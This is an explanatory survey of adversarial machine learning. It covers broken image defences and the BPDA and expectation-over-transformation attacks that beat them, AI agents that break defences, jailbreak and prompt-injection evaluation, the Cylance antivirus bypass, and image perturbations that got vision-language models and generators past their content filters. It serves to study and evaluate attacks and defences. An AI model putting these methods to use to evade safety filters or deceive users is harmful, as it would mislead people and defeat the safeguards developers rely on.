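The verifier did clearly better than the older method, but more than half of the L-infinity attacks still succeeded. Its training used only L-infinity attacks, which may be why it gave almost no protection against L2 attacks on two of the data sets. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier caught only 22% of L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adaptive examples from training, 99.8% of attacks succeeded.

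These modest figures are more believable than the near-perfect ones of 2018. The system handles roughly 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 when ordinary errors and false alarms are counted. Tramèr's theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists with about 40% accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% researchers had reached by 2021.

In *GraphRectify* (2026), the same two researchers ask whether an owner who replaces a classifier can keep its detector. Their method learns to translate the new network's features into a form that the old detector can use. Against four attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the reused detector had a higher overall AUROC than one trained from scratch. However, a higher AUROC does not by itself mean that few attacks get through.

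*USAD* revives the statistical approach and tests a batch of inputs at a time. It measures how widely the batch's features spread and how they respond to random noise, then compares the results with those for ordinary images. To keep the false alarm rate at a chosen level, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and measures how large a difference could arise by chance. With batches of ten images and a budget of 4/255, it detected almost every attack. Harmless changes in the traffic can also trigger it, because it tests for any difference from the ordinary images.

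The researchers report that USAD withstood an adaptive attack they designed. That is better evidence than a test with only static attacks, but Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector also failed, and their second succeeded. USAD's tests also used batches in which at least 20% of the images were adversarial. If 100 adversarial images are spread evenly through a million and the images are tested in batches of ten, only about one batch in a thousand contains any adversarial images, and it usually contains just one, or 10% of the batch.

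## Why did so many published defences fail?

Many defences failed because they relied on gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues had already found in networks trained on one-step attacks. These defences made the gradient zero, random or misleading, which stopped attacks such as PGD from working but left the models hardly more robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measured how common the problem was. The researchers examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The defences in seven of them relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these defences completely and one partly, within the original papers' perturbation budgets. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and describe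 three kinds.

### Steps with no slope

A defence "shatters" the gradient if it includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a model rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth and computes its score for the correct class as 3z₁ − 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the rounded values. Pixels of 0.56 and 0.23 become 0.6 and 0.2, so the score is 1.4. A tiny change to either pixel doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started.

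The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from input to output, and its gradient in a backward pass, from output to input. The attacker keeps the real rounding in the forward pass but replaces it with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. Rounding changes a pixel only a little, so the simplest replacement is a function that does nothing and has a slope of 1:

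∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Here g is the rounding and f is the rest of the model. In the example, the gradient becomes (3, −2), so the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the pixels become 0.53 and 0.26. The model rounds these to 0.5 and 0.3, and the score falls to 0.9.

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes works much worse or not at all.

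Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against a defence that simplifies images, for example by JPEG compression, and against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The inventors of thermometer encoding wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The inventors' own attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 0%.

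Combining the encoding with adversarial training gave 80% accuracy under the inventors' own attack, but BPDA cut this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The combined network had trained against the inventors' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

A gradient can also exist and still mislead. One of the nine papers proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, as a sign that an image is adversarial:

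LID(x) = −1 / [ average over i of log( rᵢ / r_k ) ]

where rᵢ is the distance from the image's features to those of its i-th nearest neighbour in a batch of clean images, and k is the number of neighbours. If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the LID is about 1.4. If they are at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 7.1. Adversarial images tended to have high values. The inventors tried to evade the measure by adding it to the Carlini-Wagner attack, and never succeeded.

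That was a warning sign, because the attack had no limit on the size of the change. The neighbours change as the image moves, so the gradient for the current neighbours is a poor guide. Athalye and colleagues simply ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of ordinary images. (The inventors had said that they did not intend LID as a defence.)

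### Random answers and long loops

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many runs. This method, called expectation over transformation, was also used to make the 3D-printed turtle. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off neurons at random, had been tested by its inventors only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten runs at each step, reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

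Another defence resized each ImageNet picture at random and padded it to 331 × 331 pixels. Its inventors attacked a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns and said that attacking many more would be computationally impossible. But an attacker does not have to try all of the roughly 12,500 possible patterns, because a fresh random sample at each step gives a good enough average. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten, and they still got the label they wanted on every image.

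In the remaining kind, the defence runs a long loop before it classifies the input. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative network to replace the input with a similar, more natural-looking image. The gradient passes back through every round of the loop, and each round multiplies it by some factor. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger.

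An attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN's generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, so the attacker solves

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. This gradient passes through G only once. The search always found a digit that the classifier misread, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed without the defence.

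These digits failed against the real Defense-GAN. Its search loop is imperfect and slightly changes even the generator's own images, which was enough to undo the attack. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time, so this defence was only partly broken. BPDA alone broke PixelDefend.

### Claimed and measured accuracy

| Defence | Data and budget | Result in the original paper | Accuracy measured by Athalye and colleagues |
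|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Inventors' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet, small L2 budget | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
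| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 | About 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, about 4/255 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences whose figures held up were both forms of adversarial training. The cascade version trains a second network partly on attacks made with a first network. Its original evaluation used a strong attack and so reported little robustness.

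### Why adversarial training survived

PGD adversarial training trains the model on images found by following the gradient and does not hide that gradient, so attacks still work as intended but succeed less often. In the original CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, attacks with more steps reduced accuracy further, as one would expect when the gradient is not hidden. Accuracy was 56.1% under one-step attacks, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Examples transferred from a separately trained copy were weaker than direct attacks and left 64.2% accuracy.

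Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and takes more computation. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. With seven PGD steps, each training update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts and a perturbation budget of 0.3.

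The sparse attacks showed that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited resistance to other kinds of changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that this training scales poorly with model size.

Robust accuracy has improved since 2017. It is usually measured with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), relies on a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their robust accuracy ranged from 43.21% for a 2020 model to 70.69% for a 2023 model. Even the best of these models misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack, although the task has only ten classes and people hardly notice the changes to the images.

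### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Masking cannot inflate a result that comes from a proof. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard proof in 2019, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. Moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The share of copies that get each label therefore cannot change quickly. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a share p above one half, no change with an L2 distance below

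R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, this is a typical shift of about 1.5 per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

In practice, p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and each answer needs many runs of the model. The guarantee also covers only whether the label changes, not whether it is correct. An attacker can still make changes that are larger than the guarantee covers but that people overlook. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites one such attack on certified defences, the Shadow Attack.

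### Signs of a misleading test

Athalye and colleagues list results that suggest an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The inventors of thermometer encoding had reported this without drawing the conclusion: transferred examples cut accuracy to 67%, and their white-box attack only to 80%.
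- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A defence can pass all these checks and still be weak. Athalye and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, make claims that others can test, and publish the code and trained model. Only four of the nine papers had complete code available. Limiting the attacker's computing time proves little, because a defence that slows an attack from one second to ten is no more robust.

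Most importantly, the researchers must design an attack for the finished defence, and a new one if they change the defence. They should also count the defence as failing on an image if any of their attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another on the other half, the defence has 50% accuracy against each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can use both.

The quality of the attacks matters too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which compares attacks using the same number of forward and backward passes for each. AttackBench records the best perturbation found during an attack, whereas many software libraries return only the last.

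### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 adaptive attacks were the accepted standard for testing defences, but researchers often attacked their own defences poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors of those defences had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must suit the defence it targets.

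*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits their guidelines with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention, but gives no count to support this judgement. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) finds that most work on defences for AI agents still tests them only against fixed attacks.

### Can AI agents break defences?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can break defences by themselves. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a set budget. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers, and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

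The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. An earlier version of the paper shows where an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defences:

| Step | Defences for which the agent completed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
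| Make PGD work | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Gradient masking also stopped some attacks. When the gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found the right fix. Giving the agents a published paper on how to break the defence did not help much.

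A defence that survives these agents has therefore passed only a weak test. The agents were also built on models from 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have since become far better at long programming tasks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents given a library of attacks on language models and a script for scoring new ones invented algorithms that beat all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with. This weakens the case that attack design cannot be automated, though these agents improved general attacks and did not study one defence at a time.

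### Why language models are harder to test

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that the field has moved to a harder problem before solving the easier one. With images, researchers can agree on a limit to how much each pixel may change, such as 8/255, and count how many images the model mislabels. There is no natural limit of this kind for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse, because any text might work.

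An attack's success is also hard to define. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses.

The worst case is also harder to find in text. Gradients help less because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Rando and colleagues say that people still find better attacks than automated methods do, which leaves defenders without a strong attack to train or test against. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

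They consider several objections. One is that the field is finally working on real security problems instead of toy ones. Another is that jailbreaks may be simpler to prevent than image attacks, because a language model must never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must answer "guacamole" when shown guacamole. They reply to the second that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the worst case has barely changed. They advise researchers to state whether a study aims to show a real danger or to examine a small problem defined well enough to measure progress.

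Later tests support the warning about fixed attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attackers got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let one language model attack another and learn from its replies. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time when counting only the first round, but between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time with 15 rounds.

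The claim that there has been no progress is harder to defend. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000. These estimates let people compare models without a formal budget, but they reflect only the attacks the testers tried, and a better attack could lower them.

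Some defences for agents have also held up under adaptive testing. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that fixed tests often made them look much better than they were. Five almost completely stopped the fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but of these only Progent also stopped the adaptive attack.

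## Did these attacks matter outside the laboratory?

A real attacker may not need to hide the changes made to an input, but researchers spent years breaking and repairing defences against changes too small to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an invisible change. They found none, although the defences in more than fifty papers had been tested almost entirely against such changes.

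### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues compared what different attackers have to preserve:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable. The viewers are on the pirate's side, so they put up with cropping or a film of a television screen.
- A spammer must deliver an advertisement, and a malware author needs a program that works. Both can build everything else from scratch.
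- A banned visitor who has to pass face recognition cameras and human guards can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary face.
- A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face can show the camera anything.

The usual test allows the attacker only a small perturbation to a randomly chosen image, which fits none of these cases. Researchers often justified this test with the example of a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car already has to cope with missing ones.

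They also showed that a network that is robust within a small perturbation budget can still fail outside it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had survived many attacks within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, leaving the digits readable to people, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six queries.

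Defences can even help an attacker who sends ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, because many defences lower accuracy on such images. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues cite, a particular defended network would be worth using instead of an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument because he thought the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models.

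### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

A security company then gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. According to the researchers, the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The pages in a small sample of the rest used tricks that had been known for decades.

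They also described Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning helps most. The verdict doesn't come immediately, so a spammer may not learn what caused it. This system is much harder to attack than a standalone model that returns a label for every query.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners and the third-placed team both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Query counts, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, therefore leave out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only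 three gave any cost in money.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. A phishing page contains no record of how its author made it, and the sample came from one company in one month. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds little independent support.

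### Teaching a program to disguise malware

Malware is a good test of the sceptics' case because malware writers have a strong motive to evade classifiers. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that examines Windows programs without running them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. The actions were edits meant to leave the malware working, such as renaming a section of the file, adding an unused function, appending bytes or compressing the file. The agent saw only the classifier's verdict, and earned 10 points if the file passed as harmless and nothing otherwise.

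After a training budget of 50,000 edits, the agent got up to ten edits on each of 200 new files per collection. Anderson and colleagues compared it with edits chosen at random:

| Malware | Evasion by the agent | Evasion by random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

With at most 200 files per row, a gap of one percentage point is two files or fewer, so training the agent made almost no difference. Random edits also worked on commercial scanners. For the mixed collection, the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's edits, and to 16 after random ones. These results support the sceptics, since random edits worked about as well as optimised ones.

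Like the Boundary Attack, this attack uses only the model's final classification. But the edited file must still run, whereas any set of pixel values is a valid picture. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, two no longer worked. Retraining the classifier on evasive ransomware cut the agent's success rate from 12% to 8%, but the classifier may have learned to recognise traces that the editing software leaves in every file it changes.

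Later agents did better. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that one agent evaded a well-known commercial antivirus product 70% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients, but says that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep the ones that work best.

### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a single addition that let most malware evade Cylance's commercial antivirus software. The software used a neural network to score programs from −1000 for malicious to +1000 for harmless. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the researchers were not machine learning experts. They turned on detailed logging to see the scores, then reverse-engineered the software. It computed 7,000 features for each file, many of which depended on strings, the pieces of readable text inside the file.

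The software also had a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of harmless programs, one of which was an online game, which the researchers later identified as *Rocket League*. They guessed that the network had learned to give higher scores to files containing text from this game. They bought the game, extracted its strings and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, which raised its score from −852 to 999. About 60 kilobytes of the text were enough. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

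CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's success rate as reportedly about 85%, but 50% in Cylance's own tests. SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass". Cylance issued a patch three days after learning of the problem, but in September Skylight Cyber found that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

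Like an adversarial patch, the bypass is one fixed addition that works on many inputs. The researchers had the whole model, as in a white-box attack, but they used no gradient. They also had no reason to keep the change small, since nobody reads the end of a program file. The closest earlier attack is Lowd and Meek's, which padded spam with words from legitimate email.

Other researchers used a method more like the image attacks. They altered files using gradients from a surrogate malware detector, then sent them to the real one. Most of the files evaded detection, according to a case record reproduced by PromptRiskDB. The Cylance bypass was also carried out by researchers, and neither record shows that criminals used the method.

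### When people trust a model's account of a picture

In May 2026 Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues responded to the sceptics in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. People now ask vision-language models whether a photograph is real, whether a medicine is safe or which product to buy. These users can see the picture too, so a visible change might warn them. If the change is hard to see, they have no sign that the model is describing something else. Training the model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests does not help, because its answer already matches what it perceives.

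The attack itself is old. It runs PGD on several public CLIP encoders at once, in the way that Liu and colleagues had attacked several classifiers in 2016:

maximise over x: Σ sim( f(x), f(target) ), subject to ‖x − x_source‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the encoders f, and sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of features. The target can be another picture or text, since CLIP handles both. The researchers usually ran 15,000 steps with a budget of 8/255, then sent the result to commercial models whose weights they did not have.

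In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-known historical events, including the Moon landing and the attacks of September 11, to match the text "fake news". They then asked each model five times whether each event was real. An image version of Gemini 3 called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 97.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%.

To test identity manipulation, they altered photographs of ten public figures to resemble one another, which gave 90 images:

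| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not in this test because they refuse to identify people in pictures.

The researchers also attacked content filters. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. After the researchers altered the photographs to match pictures of dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, and the cartoons kept the explicit content. Two commercial detectors of explicit images also classified the altered photographs as neutral. In another test, Gemini's image generator refused every request to show a public figure smoking a cigar by a pool, but accepted 86% after the researchers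 altered the photographs.

The reported figures therefore cover quite different tasks, from making Gemini name a chosen person (22%) to getting Grok's image generator to accept explicit photographs altered to match dolls (100%).

Some smaller tests had more alarming results. One used a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, altered to match a prenatal supplement. Five of six models called it safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine. In a shopping test, every model favoured a $50 watch over a $440 one when the cheaper watch's image was altered to match a Rolex.

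The answer to the sceptics is convincing for the tests in which a person relies on the model's judgement, but it does not really apply to the content filters. Like viewers of a pirated boxing match, someone who wants a forbidden picture wants its content to stay recognisable but would probably accept visible noise.

### Limits of the attack

The attack changes how a model interprets an image, but not its stored knowledge or what it can look up. Someone who asks "Who died today?" will not get a living celebrity's name, whatever the picture shows. An attacker who also writes the question can get around this. Zhang and colleagues took a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered the image to match a photograph of Elon Musk and asked Grok "who is it?" The answer, "Elon Musk", is false only when someone reads it with the headline.

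Readable text in an image also makes the attack harder. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed against every model. They had to alter the whole screenshot, and even that failed when the question drew attention to the text. Medicine boxes required a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Long answers can also reveal the attack. For example, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes but called them Air Jordans.

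Even the smaller changes can be visible in high-resolution pictures. The tests measured the models' answers, not how many people would notice the changes or believe the answers. The researchers chose the source and target pictures by hand. They say that real adversaries might start to use such attacks, so their results show a danger but do not document any harm. They reported the problem to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and received no response.

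### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some artists have used poisoning against companies that collect their pictures without permission to train image generators. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago described in 2023, alters a picture before the artist posts it online. The method is a form of clean-label poisoning close to the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues. A picture of a dog keeps its correct caption, but its features resemble those of a cat, so a model trained on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' tests, about 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of a single subject.

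In 2025 another group presented LightShed, which detects Nightshade's changes and removes them. Nightshade is public, so anyone can run it on clean pictures and train a network on the results. LightShed recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time. Like the inventors of broken defences, artists must choose their protection first, and a company that has already copied a picture can wait for a better way to clean it. Nightshade may still raise the cost of using pictures without permission, but tests on models that researchers trained themselves do not show that it has damaged a commercial model.

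### Documented incidents

Criminals do evade machine learning systems. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI by the research organisation MITRE, rated evasion as "Realized" rather than "Demonstrated". One of its cases concerns ID.me, a service that checks people's identities for government agencies. A man used stolen personal details and photographs of himself in wigs to get fake driving licences. He then uploaded the licences with selfies, and the service matched the two. He made at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California, dozens of which succeeded, and received at least $3.4 million.

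This fraud needed no perturbation, and the face matching gave the right answer, since both pictures showed the same man. The phishing pages of July 2022 were also real attacks, but they didn't involve a computed perturbation like those in the image attacks either. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) treats them as evidence that criminals are turning to adversarial techniques, but adds that these criminals rely on their knowledge of phishing and may not use the methods known from image research. Whether criminals use adversarial examples therefore depends partly on the definition. If any input designed to fool a model counts, spammers have been using them for over twenty years.

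Copying a hosted model through its answers is more likely to have been used in practice, since Anthropic and three American security agencies accused companies of it in 2026. Those companies had an obvious commercial motive, and the copying requires only ordinary access to the service and many accounts.
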